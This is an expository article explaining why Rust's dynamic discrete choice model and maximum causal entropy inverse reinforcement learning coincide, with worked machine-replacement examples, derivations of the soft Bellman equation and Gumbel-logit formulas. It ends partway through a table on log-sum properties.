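# From extreme-value utility shocks to the soft Bellman equation: why the Rust model and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning coincide

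## Sequential choice and the variation an optimal rule cannot explain

Dynamic discrete choice models, from econometrics, and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from machine learning, are two methods for inferring what a person was trying to achieve from a record of their decisions over time. In both, a decision maker repeatedly picks one action from a short list, and each choice affects the situation in which the next one is made. For example, a worker decides whether to stay in a job, or a maintenance manager decides whether to replace an engine. The best-known econometric version goes back to *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studied how one superintendent ran the bus fleet of Madison, Wisconsin. The machine-learning version dates from 2010, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described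 it as the most popular formulation in its field at the time.

The two literatures developed separately and for different purposes, but Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Researchers in both had to address the same problem. The standard theory of optimal decisions predicts that a person in a given situation does the same thing every time, but real people's choices vary.

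### The Markov decision problem

Both fields start from the Markov decision problem, a model of choice over time that Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard worked out around 1960. It has five ingredients. The state s describes the situation at the start of a period, and the action a is what the decision maker does in that period. The reward r(s,a) is the payoff from taking action a in state s; a negative reward is a cost. The transition probability p(s'|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much a payoff next period counts today. With β = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period counts as much as a payoff of 0.9 now. The sets of states and actions are finite here to avoid technicalities.

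A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from state s yields an expected discounted sum of rewards,

V_π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + β r(s₁,a₁) + β² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

and the decision maker wants the policy that makes this sum as large as possible. Write V(s) for the largest value anyone can reach from s. Bellman's insight was that nobody has to search over whole plans to find it. Suppose the decision maker takes action a now and behaves optimally from the next period on. The value of doing so is

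Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. The best the decision maker can do in s is then to take the action with the highest Q:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') ].

This is the Bellman equation, called "hard" here because it contains a true maximum. Both fields arrive at a smoothed version, the "soft" Bellman equation.

Although V appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. If two different guesses at V are substituted into the right-hand side, the largest gap between the results, over all states, is at most β times the largest gap between the guesses. An operation with this property is called a contraction. Repeating it from any starting guess converges to the same V, and the error after k rounds is at most βᵏ times the initial error. V then determines Q, and the optimal policy takes the action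 with the highest Q in each state.

### A machine that wears out

In a small example, a machine is either good (G) or worn (W), and each period its operator keeps or replaces it. Keeping it costs nothing in G and 2 in W, and the machine is worn next period in either case. Replacing it costs 3 in either state and gives a good machine next period. The discount factor is 0.9. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a similar example, a two-state bus engine with the same discount factor, but a low-mileage engine there has an even chance of staying at low mileage if kept. The transitions here are deterministic to keep the arithmetic short.

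Try the rule "keep in G, replace in W". The machine then alternates between the two states, and its values satisfy

V(G) = 0 + 0.9 V(W)
V(W) = −3 + 0.9 V(G).

Substituting the first line into the second gives V(W) = −3 + 0.81 V(W), so V(W) = −3/0.19 = −15.79, and V(G) = 0.9 × (−15.79) = −14.21.

To confirm that the rule is optimal, compare both actions in both states, using these values for the future:

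Q(G, keep) = 0 + 0.9 × (−15.79) = −14.21
Q(G, replace) = −3 + 0.9 × (−14.21) = −15.79
Q(W, keep) = −2 + 0.9 × (−15.79) = −16.21
Q(W, replace) = −3 + 0.9 × (−14.21) = −15.79.

Keeping has the higher value in G, by 1.58, and replacing has the higher value in W, by 0.42. The values therefore solve the hard Bellman equation, and since that equation has only one solution, no other policy does better. Two states and two actions allow only four deterministic rules, so it is also easy to compare them directly.

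| Rule | V(G) | V(W) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in G, replace in W | −14.21 | −15.79 |
| Always keep | −18.00 | −20.00 |
| Always replace | −30.00 | −30.00 |
| Replace in G, keep in W | −30.00 | −20.00 |

Repeated substitution reaches the same solution more slowly. With an initial guess of zero for both states, the first round ignores future costs, so keeping looks best even in W, where it costs 2 and replacing costs 3. From the second round on, replacing looks better in W. The values take longer to converge, and the error bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only after 70 rounds.

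### One best action and a likelihood of zero

The optimal policy is to replace a worn machine every time. A policy that randomises in state s, say by replacing the machine nine times in ten, earns the weighted average Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a). This average never exceeds the largest Q(s,a), and equals it only if every action with positive probability ties for the best. Ties require an exact coincidence, so for almost any choice of rewards each state has a single best action. This is what economists mean by calling the optimal policy "generically" deterministic.

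In the example, if the cost of keeping a worn machine varies while replacement still costs 3, the operator always replaces in W when the cost of keeping is above 3/1.9 (about 1.579) and always keeps when it is below. At exactly 3/1.9 the two choices are equally good, so the theory allows any mixture of them and predicts no particular frequency.

Now suppose an analyst has a record of 100 periods in which machines were worn, with 90 replacements and 10 keeps. The usual way to estimate the unknown costs is maximum likelihood, which picks the costs that make the record most probable under the model. If the costs make replacement optimal, the hard model gives replacement probability 1 and keeping probability 0, so the record has probability 1⁹⁰ × 0¹⁰ = 0. If they make keeping optimal, the probability is 0⁹⁰ × 1¹⁰, which is also 0. Even one exception in a million observations would make the likelihood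 0, so a cost estimate that accounts for nearly every decision scores no better than one that accounts for hardly any.

The first model in Rust's study treats the mileage since the last replacement as the whole state of a bus engine. The optimal rule is to keep the engine below a certain mileage and replace it above, so the probability of replacement jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold. In the Madison data, however, mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300. Because decisions are monthly, a bus can cross the threshold partway through a month, but the replaced engines had averaged only about 3,200 miles a month, too few to explain the spread. Differences between bus models don't explain it either, since the 33 replacements among the 1975 GMC buses alone ranged from 121,300 miles to 387,300.

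Rust rightly objects that it is internally inconsistent to explain the variation by treating the observed action as the optimal one plus a random error. The superintendent would solve an optimisation problem in the model, but the statistical analysis would treat him as departing from the solution at random. The solution would also not account for those departures, although a superintendent who knew he would make mistakes would value the future differently.

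### Two repairs

Econometricians attribute the variation to information that the decision maker has and the analyst lacks. The superintendent notices things that are not in the odometer data, such as an odd noise or a free slot in the workshop. Each action's utility therefore includes a shock ε(a) that only the decision maker observes, and the decision maker picks the action with the highest total of Q(s,a) and ε(a). A worn machine stays in service when the shock for keeping it exceeds the shock for replacing it by more than the gap in Q between replacing and keeping. The choice is still deterministic and optimal for the decision maker. The analyst, who knows only the distribution of the shocks, can assign a probability to each action, and every probability is positive if the shocks can take any value. Assumptions about how the shocks enter utility and evolve over time keep the problem solvable,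 and a particular choice of distribution gives simple formulas.

Machine-learning researchers put the randomness into the policy itself. They measure how spread out a policy is by its entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely; for two actions the maximum is log 2, about 0.69. Some methods add a multiple of this entropy to the reward in every period, so that the best policy gives each action some probability. Researchers originally did this because a learning algorithm that never tries an action collects no data about it. Other methods start from observed behaviour and select the highest-entropy policy among those that reproduce certain averages in the data, so that the analyst assumes no more structure than is needed to match those averages. In Rawat's account, the learning algorithm randomises because it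 lacks information about its environment, while the economic decision maker only appears to randomise, because the observer does not know everything that matters to the choice.

### Why both fields want the reward

In an ordinary Markov decision problem, the reward is given and the policy is unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Thirteen years earlier, Rust had described the bus study in a footnote as solving the "inverse" problem of operations research, which is to infer the objective from the decisions. Economists usually call this structural estimation. Both fields use the same kind of data, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes as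 a fixed log of states, actions and next states, without rewards. Kang's examples range from physicians' treatment decisions to the flying of expert helicopter pilots.

An analyst who wanted only the policy could estimate it without inferring a reward, by counting how often people take each action in each state. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning, and its counterpart in economics is the reduced-form model. But a policy estimated this way can predict wrongly when circumstances change. Suppose the price of a new machine rises from 3 to 4. In the old record, the operator replaces every worn machine, so a copy of that policy would go on replacing them. Under the reward, however, replacing whenever the machine is worn is now worth −4/0.19 = −21.05 in W, while keeping it forever is still worth −2/0.1 = −20. The operator should therefore stop replacing machines altogether,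 even though the old record contains no instance of the operator keeping a worn one.

Rawat and Rust give a full-scale example of the same reasoning. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has changed so little that past data are a poor guide to the effect of a cut. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the market would behave under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Working out who gains requires knowing people's preferences as well as predicting their behaviour, which is a large part of why economists estimate preferences. Machine-learning researchers more often want the reward as an input for training. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a model with 360 million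 parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes the model recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on a global measure of quality. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's general argument for this approach, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

That case assumes that the analyst has found the right reward, but behaviour alone rarely determines which reward is right. In the machine example, with the cost of keeping a worn machine fixed at 2, every replacement price between 0 and 3.8 leads to the same rule. Ng and Russell treated the fact that many rewards fit the same behaviour as the central difficulty of IRL. The variation that an optimal rule cannot explain gives more information about the reward once a model allows for it. For example, 90 replacements in 100 decisions imply a larger difference in value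 between the two actions than 55 do. Rust similarly notes that, for the buses, the threshold model reduces all the evidence to a single number and can identify at most one cost parameter, whereas a model with unobserved shocks can identify several. Even then, more than one reward can fit the same choice probabilities.

### One notation, two vocabularies

Most of the apparent differences between the fields are differences in terminology, so the table uses one symbol for each object. The parameter σ appears only in the repaired model, where it measures how much randomness the model allows. Setting σ to zero recovers the hard problem.

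| Symbol | Meaning | Name in econometrics | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(s,a) | Payoff this period that depends on the observed state and the action | Flow utility, per-period payoff | Reward |
| p | Probability of the next state, given state and action | Law of motion | Transition kernel, dynamics |
| β | Weight on next period's value | Discount factor | Discount factor, usually written γ |
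| π | Probability of each action, given the observed state | Conditional choice probability | Policy |
| Q(s,a) | Value of taking a now and continuing optimally, before the current shock | Choice-specific value | Q-function, action value |
| V(s) | Value of being in s; with shocks, the average over them | Integrated value, Emax | Value function, soft value |
| σ | Size of the random part | Scale of the shocks | Temperature, weight on entropy |

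A few shared terms still cause confusion. To an economist, a "policy" is usually a tax or a regulation, part of the environment in which people choose. As Rawat points out, the discount factor describes a person's patience in economics, while in reinforcement learning it is often a tuning parameter, and a value below 1 also keeps infinite sums finite. Reinforcement learning normally takes the reward as known, whereas economists estimate utility from data, but IRL estimates the reward too.

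## Separability and conditional independence: how unseen shocks leave the problem solvable

Adding shocks enlarges the state. The operator of the machine now knows how large the current shocks are as well as whether the machine is worn. A period therefore begins with the pair (s,ε), where ε lists one shock ε(a) for each action. Write U(s,ε,a) for the total utility of action a this period, and J(s,ε) for the highest value the operator can reach from (s,ε). Bellman's argument still applies:

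J(s,ε) = maxₐ { U(s,ε,a) + β E[ J(s',ε') | s,ε,a ] }.

This equation is very hard to solve. Shocks usually range over the whole real line, so a computer has to approximate J on a grid of shock values. With 100 grid points for each of the two shocks, the machine example has 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000 unknowns instead of two. In the bus study, Rust needed about a minute on an IBM PC to solve for 90 unknowns, and the same grid would have increased that number to 900,000.

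The analyst also needs the probability of each action in each observed state, which is the total probability of the shocks for which that action is best. But the boundary between keeping and replacing depends on the expected future value, an unknown function of those same shocks. A maximum-likelihood search has to repeat the whole calculation for every trial value of the costs.

There is also a theoretical obstacle, which Rust (1985) pointed out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*. Unbounded shocks can make J unbounded, and the standard proof that the Bellman equation is a contraction covers only bounded functions. In this working paper, published in a journal in 1988, Rust removed all three obstacles with two assumptions and some mild regularity conditions.

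### The two assumptions

Additive separability means that each action has its own shock and that the shock adds to the reward:

U(s,ε,a) = r(s,a) + ε(a).

Conditional independence restricts how the state and the shocks evolve. In general, the probability density of the next pair (s',ε') could depend on everything in the current period, including ε. Under conditional independence it factors into two parts:

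p(s',ε' | s,ε,a) = q(ε' | s') p(s' | s,a).

The current shocks ε do not appear on the right-hand side. The next observed state depends only on the current observed state and the action, and the next shocks depend only on the next observed state. An odd noise may lead the operator to replace the machine this month, and the replacement affects the machine's condition next month. But once we know the current condition and the action, the noise doesn't help predict next month's condition or shocks.

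This assumption is weaker than the one in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007), which is that shocks are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) over time. The density q(ε|s) can differ between states, so worn machines may have more variable shocks than good ones. Successive shocks can then be statistically dependent, because this month's shock influences the action, which influences next month's state, which determines the distribution of next month's shocks. The shocks for keeping and replacing in the same month may also be correlated. Rust notes that the next shocks could also depend on the current state and action, as long as they do not depend on the current shocks. The analyst would then need last month's state and action to know this month's shock distribution.

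### How the current shock drops out of the future

Take the expected future value in the Bellman equation and write it out as a sum over next states and an integral over next shocks:

E[ J(s',ε') | s,ε,a ] = Σ ∫ J(s',ε') p(s',ε' | s,ε,a) dε'.

Conditional independence replaces the joint density with its two factors:

= Σ ∫ J(s',ε') q(ε' | s') p(s' | s,a) dε'.

Since p(s'|s,a) does not involve ε', it can move outside the integral:

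= Σ p(s' | s,a) ∫ J(s',ε') q(ε' | s') dε'.

The remaining integral is a single number for each s'. It is the expected value of arriving in s' before seeing the shocks there, which is the smoothed value V(s'). The expected future value is therefore

= Σ p(s' | s,a) V(s'),

and the current shock no longer appears in it.

So far the argument has used only conditional independence. With additive separability, everything except the current shock fits into the choice-specific value:

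Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s' | s,a) V(s')

J(s,ε) = maxₐ { Q(s,a) + ε(a) }.

Averaging the second line over the shocks gives

V(s) = ∫ maxₐ { Q(s,a) + ε(a) } q(ε | s) dε.

The equations for Q and V now form a closed system without J. Rust solves for the expected future value, which has one unknown for each pair (s,a), or four for the machine. Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, solve for V(s), which has one unknown for each state, or two for the machine. This is no more than the problem has without shocks. *Solving Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) compares the two formulations, and either solution gives the other in one step.

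### The social surplus function

What remains is the average of a maximum. Its exact form depends on the distribution of the shocks, but its most useful properties do not. For any list of values v, with one entry v(a) per action, define

G(v | s) = ∫ maxₐ { v(a) + ε(a) } q(ε | s) dε,

so that V(s) = G(Q(s,·) | s). The economist Daniel McFadden called G the social surplus function. In that reading, ε varies across a population of consumers who each pick one option, and G is their average utility.

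G is finite if the shocks have finite means. This condition excludes the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean because its tails are too heavy. For one-period choices, *How McFadden met Rockafellar and learnt to do more with less* (Sørensen and Fosgerau, 2020) avoids this requirement by subtracting the largest shock from the maximum before averaging.

If every entry of v rises by the same amount c, the maximum rises by c whatever the shocks are, so G(v + c) = G(v) + c. The best action stays the same, so choices depend only on differences between values.

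G is also convex in v. For any fixed shocks, the maximum is convex because it is taken over affine functions of v, and averaging over the shocks preserves convexity.

Rust also lists the property that multiplying v by a positive number k multiplies G by k. This is false for a fixed distribution of shocks. When all values are zero, multiplying them by k changes nothing, so the property would require G(0) = 0. But G(0) is the expected value of the largest shock, which is normally positive when the shocks have mean zero. The property would hold if the shocks were also multiplied by k, and Rust's main theorem does not need it.

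The most important property is that the slope of G with respect to v(a) equals the probability of choosing a. Rust credits it to Williams (1977) and to Daly and Zachary, and economists call it the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem. To prove it, raise v(a) by a small amount h and consider what happens to the maximum:

- If a was already the best action, the maximum rises by exactly h.
- If a is still not the best action after the increase, the maximum does not change.
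- If the increase makes a the best action, the maximum rises by something between 0 and h.

Averaging over all shocks gives

h × Pr(a is best before) ≤ change in G ≤ h × Pr(a is best after).

Now divide by h and let h shrink to zero. If exact ties have probability zero, as they do when the shocks have a joint density, the probability that the increase switches the choice also shrinks to zero. Both bounds then approach the same number, and a small decrease in v(a) leads to the same limit. Hence

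∂G / ∂v(a) = Pr(a is best).

Sørensen and Fosgerau show that G is differentiable everywhere exactly when ties have probability zero. Where ties occur with positive probability, G has a kink, and its possible slopes there are the choice probabilities that result from different ways of breaking the tie. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) derives the same slope relation for models that replace the shocks with a convex penalty on the choice probabilities.

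### Rust's general theorem

These pieces give the main result of Rust's working paper. Under additive separability, conditional independence and the regularity conditions, the policy is

π(a | s) = ∂G(Q(s,·) | s) / ∂Q(s,a),

and V is the only bounded solution of

V(s) = G( r(s,·) + β Σ p(s' | s,·) V(s') | s ).

With finitely many states and actions, the theorem holds for any shock distribution that has a density and finite means.

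The uniqueness of V follows from a contraction argument. If two guesses at V differ by at most Δ in any state, the resulting values of Q(s,a) differ by at most βΔ, because future values enter Q as an average multiplied by β. For any fixed shocks, the action that was best under the first guess is still available under the second, and its total value has fallen by at most βΔ, so the maximum falls by at most βΔ. Swapping the two guesses shows that the maximum also rises by at most βΔ. Since this holds for all shocks, it holds for the average over them, and the updated guesses differ by at most βΔ. Repeated substitution therefore converges just as fast as in the hard problem. The argument still works when the shocks are unbounded, because both sides of the comparison use the same shocks and only the difference in Q matters.

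The machine example has an exact solution when the shocks follow a simple distribution. Suppose that each shock has mean zero and that the difference ε(keep) − ε(replace) is uniform between −2 and 2, whatever the state. Since G now stands for the surplus function, the formulas below spell out the two states as good and worn. Write d for Q(s,keep) − Q(s,replace). The operator keeps the machine when the difference in shocks is above −d. If d lies between −2 and 2, this has probability (d + 2)/4, and the surplus is

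V(s) = Q(s,replace) + (d + 2)²/8.

The slope of this expression with respect to Q(s,keep) is (d + 2)/4, which is the probability of keeping the machine, as the theorem requires.

Replacing has the same Q in both states, because it always costs 3 and leads to a good machine. Let D = V(good) − V(worn). Then d is 3 − 0.9D for a good machine and 1 − 0.9D for a worn one, and subtracting one surplus from the other gives

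D = [ (5 − 0.9D)² − (3 − 0.9D)² ] / 8 = 2 − 0.45D.

So D = 2/1.45 = 1.38, and d is 1.76 for a good machine and −0.24 for a worn one. This gives V(good) = −12.34 and V(worn) = −13.72, which are higher than the hard problem's −14.21 and −15.79 because the operator can take advantage of favourable shocks.

| Probability of replacing the machine | Good | Worn |
|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 0 | 1 |
| Shocks added to the Q-values of the hard problem | 0.105 | 0.605 |
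| Shocks included in the operator's planning | 0.060 | 0.560 |

The middle row is for an operator who responds to each shock but plans as though there will be no more. This is close to the inconsistency that Rust criticised in models with random errors. An operator who expects future shocks knows that a convenient time to replace the machine may come, so a worn machine is less of a burden. The gap between V(good) and V(worn) falls from 1.58 to 1.38, and replacement becomes less likely in both states.

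### A static problem with Q in place of utility

In a one-period choice model, the probability of an action is the slope of G with respect to that action's reward. The dynamic model uses the same function, with Q-values in place of rewards. Keane, Todd and Wolpin (2011), in *The Structural Estimation of Behavioral Models*, therefore call the dynamic model "a static model in disguise". In their view, the only essential difference is that Q is harder to compute, because it requires solving the dynamic problem.

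If actions have no effect on the next state, the future term β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') is the same for every action. Adding the same number to every action's value does not affect choices, so the term drops out, leaving McFadden's static model. When actions do affect the next state, Rust interprets the future term as a "shadow price" for their consequences. For example, keeping a good machine saves 3 today but leaves the operator with a worn machine instead of a good one next month, which lowers the discounted future value by 0.9 × 1.38 = 1.24. The net advantage is the 1.76 found above.

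Conditional independence also simplifies the likelihood. Given the current observed state, earlier states and actions do not help to predict the current action. The probability of a record, given its first state, is therefore the product of its choice probabilities π(a|s) and transition probabilities p(s'|s,a). An analyst can estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each state follows each state-action pair, and then use the choices to estimate the costs. The record of 90 replacements and 10 keeps, which was impossible in the hard model, now contributes π(replace|worn)⁹⁰ × π(keep|worn)¹⁰, which is positive whenever both probabilities are positive.

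The shocks also help the search for the best-fitting costs. In the hard problem, the value function has a kink at the cost where the operator is indifferent. Norets (2010), in *Continuity and differentiability of expected value functions in dynamic discrete choice models*, proves that expected values are differentiable in the parameters when some state variables, like the shocks here, do not affect the transition probabilities. A computer can then use slopes to find better parameter values.

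### Removing the assumptions one at a time

Rust conceded that conditional independence is a strong assumption and tested it on the bus data. *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics* (2025) treats independence over time as a reference point that may be wrong. The machine example shows what goes wrong without each assumption.

Suppose first that the shock for keeping is permanent. One operator has a skilled mechanic and gains an extra 1 each period it keeps the machine. Another has a poor mechanic and loses 1 each period it does so. With the skilled mechanic, keeping a worn machine costs 1, so the operator never replaces it, and V(worn) is −1/0.1 = −10. With the poor mechanic, keeping costs 1 when the machine is good and 3 when it is worn, so the operator does best to replace every worn machine, and V(worn) is −3.9/0.19 = −20.5. The discounted future value after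 keeping a worn machine is therefore −9 for the first operator and −18.5 for the second. This value depends on the current shock, so no single Q(worn,keep) applies to both.

The observed state is also no longer enough to predict choices. An operator who kept a worn machine last month must have the skilled mechanic and will certainly keep it again, so past actions contain information that the current state does not. In an example from Aguirregabiria and Mira, people may stay in an occupation because switching is costly or because they have a lasting talent for the work, and an analyst who ignores the talent will misjudge the cost of switching.

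A common remedy is to assume a small number of unobserved types. In a 1997 study of young men's careers, Keane and Wolpin gave each type fixed skills and added new shocks every year. Conditional independence then holds within each type, but the analyst must solve the dynamic problem once per type and average the likelihoods. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) notes that such types reintroduce dependence over time. A persistent shock that varies continuously must remain in the state, so the original difficulty returns.

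If a shock multiplies the reward, V(s) can still be a function of the observed state alone, but the difference in Q no longer determines the choice probabilities. Suppose that each month's costs are multiplied by a new factor η, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The future value does not depend on the current η. If replacing costs 1 more than keeping today and brings a discounted future gain of 1.5, the operator replaces when η is below 1.5, which has probability 0.75. If replacing costs 3 more today and brings a discounted future gain of 3.5, the operator replaces when 3η is below 3.5, which has probability 0.58. Since η averages 1, replacing is ahead by 0.5 in Q in both cases.

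An analyst could restore the additive form by defining ε(a) = (η − 1) r(s,a), since conditional independence allows the shock distribution to depend on the state. But the distribution of this shock changes whenever the reward does, so each trial value of the costs would need a new surplus function. Additive separability is thus mainly the assumption that the analyst can vary the reward while holding G fixed.

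Additive separability matters in practice because many economic shocks are multiplicative. In Keane and Wolpin's study, wages are the exponential of a sum that includes the shock, so the same shock changes a skilled worker's wage by more dollars than an unskilled worker's. In Aguirregabiria and Mira's retirement example, additive separability allows unobserved differences in how much people enjoy leisure, but not in how much they value an extra dollar of consumption.

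Finally, suppose that shocks are additive and independent from month to month, but that they affect the next observed state. A noise makes keeping the machine less attractive. It also means that a good machine, if kept, will be worn next month, whereas without the noise it will stay good. The discounted future value of keeping a good machine is then 0.9 V(worn) with the noise and 0.9 V(good) without it. The unknowns are still V(good) and V(worn), but the shock now affects both the current payoff from keeping the machine and the future value of doing so, so Q and G no longer give the choice probabilities.

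The transition data also become misleading. Operators tend to replace noisy machines, so the good machines that remain in service are mostly quiet, and the share of them that wear out understates how quickly machines wear in general. Aguirregabiria and Mira point to a similar restriction in the retirement model. An unobserved health shock can be serious enough to make someone stop working, but conditional independence prevents it from directly affecting the person's recorded health in the next period.

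## The Gumbel distribution: logit probabilities and the log-sum formula

Rust's general theorem expresses the social surplus function G as an integral over the shocks, with one dimension for each action. For most distributions, a computer has to approximate that integral. With Gumbel shocks, both G and the choice probabilities can be written using sums of exponentials, and Rust gave the Gumbel distribution as his example of one that leads to very simple formulas. The algebra concerns a single period, so we can hold the state fixed and treat Q(a) as a known number for each action a.

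### The distribution

A Gumbel variable ε with location δ and scale σ > 0 has the distribution function

Pr(ε ≤ x) = exp( −exp( −(x − δ)/σ ) ).

The Gumbel distribution with location δ and scale σ has mean δ + σγ and variance σ²π²/6, or about 1.645σ². Here γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577), not a discount factor, and π is the usual constant (about 3.14), not a policy. Psychologists know the distribution as the double exponential, and some economists call it the Weibull, a name that most statisticians use for a different distribution.

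If T has the exponential distribution with mean 1, so that Pr(T ≥ t) = exp(−t), then δ − σ log T is such a variable. It is at most x exactly when T is at least exp(−(x − δ)/σ), which has the probability shown above. The mean follows because −log T has mean γ, a standard integral that can serve as a definition of Euler's constant.

The distribution has a long right tail. With mean zero and σ = 1, its standard deviation is 1.28. A shock is more than two standard deviations above the mean about 4.2 per cent of the time, but more than two below it about 0.07 per cent of the time. An economist who uses this distribution therefore assumes that very favourable shocks are much more common than very unfavourable ones.

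### The best of several Gumbel variables

Let the shocks be independent across actions, with the same δ and σ. Three abbreviations shorten the derivations:

w(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ)
W = Σ w(b), summed over all actions b
t = exp(−(x − δ)/σ).

The total value of action a is Q(a) + ε(a). It is at most x when ε(a) is at most x − Q(a), which has probability

F_a(x) = exp( −exp( −(x − Q(a) − δ)/σ ) ) = exp(−w(a) t).

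The largest total is at most x only if every total is. Because the shocks are independent, the probabilities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

Pr(largest total ≤ x) = exp(−w(1) t) × exp(−w(2) t) × … = exp(−W t).

Writing W as exp(log W) and putting t back in gives

exp(−W t) = exp( −exp( −(x − δ − σ log W)/σ ) ).

This is a Gumbel distribution function with the same scale σ but location δ + σ log W. Statisticians call this property max-stability. It holds because the actions share a scale. If σ differed across actions, the exponents would not combine into a single term.

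The mean of a Gumbel variable is its location plus σγ, so the expected maximum is

G(Q) = δ + σγ + σ log Σ exp(Q(b)/σ).

The last term is the log-sum-exp, or log-sum. Setting δ = −σγ gives every shock a mean of zero, and the expected maximum is then exactly the log-sum. With any other location, the formula keeps the constant δ + σγ, which affects the level of V but not the choices.

### The logit probabilities

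Action a is the best choice when its total equals some x and every other total is below x. The probability density of its total is the slope of F_a. Since t changes with x at the rate −t/σ, that slope is

f_a(x) = w(a) (t/σ) exp(−w(a) t).

The probability that a is best is the integral of this density times the distribution functions of all the other totals:

π(a) = ∫ f_a(x) × (product of F_b(x) over b ≠ a) dx = ∫ w(a) (t/σ) exp(−W t) dx.

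Now change the variable of integration from x to t. As x runs from minus infinity to infinity, t falls from infinity to zero, and (t/σ) dx becomes −dt. Hence

π(a) = w(a) ∫ exp(−W t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity,
π(a) = w(a)/W = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ).

Economists call this the logit formula, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax. The ratio of two probabilities is π(a)/π(b) = exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/σ), so an analyst can estimate differences in value from choice frequencies. If an operator replaces 90 of 100 worn machines, the estimated advantage of replacing is σ log 9, or 2.20σ, and if the operator replaces 55, it is 0.20σ. Multiplying all the values and σ by the same positive number leaves the frequencies unchanged, so the analyst can estimate these differences only as multiples of σ.

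### The shock that comes with the chosen action

A small change to the same integral gives a less familiar result. Stop it at x = m instead of letting x run to infinity. The integral is then the probability that a is the best action and that its total is at most m. The variable t now runs from exp(−(m − δ)/σ) to infinity, so

Pr(a is best and largest total ≤ m) = (w(a)/W) × exp( −W exp(−(m − δ)/σ) ).

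The first factor is π(a), and the second is the probability that the largest total is at most m. Because the joint probability equals this product for every m, the best action and the largest total are independent, so knowing which action is best gives no information about how high the largest total is.

An action with a low Q is best only when its shock is unusually large. For Gumbel shocks, the larger shock exactly offsets the lower Q on average, so the expected total of the best action is the same whichever action it is.

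The expected shock follows in two steps. With mean-zero shocks the expected maximum is σ log W, and by independence it is still σ log W when we know that a was chosen. Subtracting the known part Q(a) leaves

E[ ε(a) | a is chosen ] = σ log W − Q(a) = −σ log π(a),

where the last step uses log π(a) = Q(a)/σ − log W. The less likely an action is, the larger the average shock behind it. Kang reaches the same formula by comparing a's total with the best of the others. For shocks with a nonzero mean, it gains the constant δ + σγ.

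Averaging over all the actions, each weighted by its own probability, gives

expected shock of the chosen action = −σ Σ π(a) log π(a) = σ H(π).

So the entropy of the choice probabilities appears in a model whose decision maker never randomises and has no taste for variety. It measures how much the decision maker gains, on average, from seeing the shocks before choosing. The expected maximum is then the sum of an average value and an entropy term:

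σ log Σ exp(Q(a)/σ) = Σ π(a) Q(a) + σ H(π).

### Three options worth 2, 1 and 0

Take three options with values 2, 1 and 0, mean-zero shocks and σ = 1. The exponentials sum to 11.107, whose logarithm is 2.408.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Q(a) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| exp(Q(a)) | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1.000 |
| Choice probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Average shock when chosen | 0.408 | 1.408 | 2.408 |
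| Average total when chosen | 2.408 | 2.408 | 2.408 |

The average value of the chosen option is 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1 = 1.575. Its average shock is 0.832, which equals the entropy of the three probabilities. The two add up to the log-sum of 2.408, up to rounding. Someone who always took option 1 without looking at the shocks would get 2 on average. Responding to the shocks lowers the average value by 0.425 but raises the average shock from 0 to 0.832. If the shocks had location zero instead of mean zero, the probabilities would be the same and every average total would be 0.577 higher, so the log-sum of 2.408 would become 2.985.

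The same arithmetic lets a program sample an action with softmax probabilities without computing the sum W. The program adds independent Gumbel noise to each score and picks the action with the largest total, a method machine-learning researchers call the Gumbel-max trick. To generate each noise value with location 0 and scale 1, it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log u). For example, draws of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95 give noise of −0.19, 1.50 and 2.97. Adding these to the scores 2, 1 and 0 gives totals of 1.81, 2.50 and 2.97, so the program picks option 3. Over many repetitions, it picks option 3 about 9 per cent of the time.

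### Four properties of the log-sum

Write L(v) = σ log Σ exp(v(a)/σ) for any list of values v with n entries.

**Bounds.** The sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times that term. Taking logarithms and multiplying by σ gives

max v ≤ L(v) ≤ max v + σ log n.

The log-sum equals the upper bound when all the values are equal. It approaches the maximum as σ shrinks to zero, as these figures for the values 2, 1 and 0 show.

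| σ | Average value of the choice | Average shock | Log-sum | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.851 | 0.221 | 2.071 | 2.549 |
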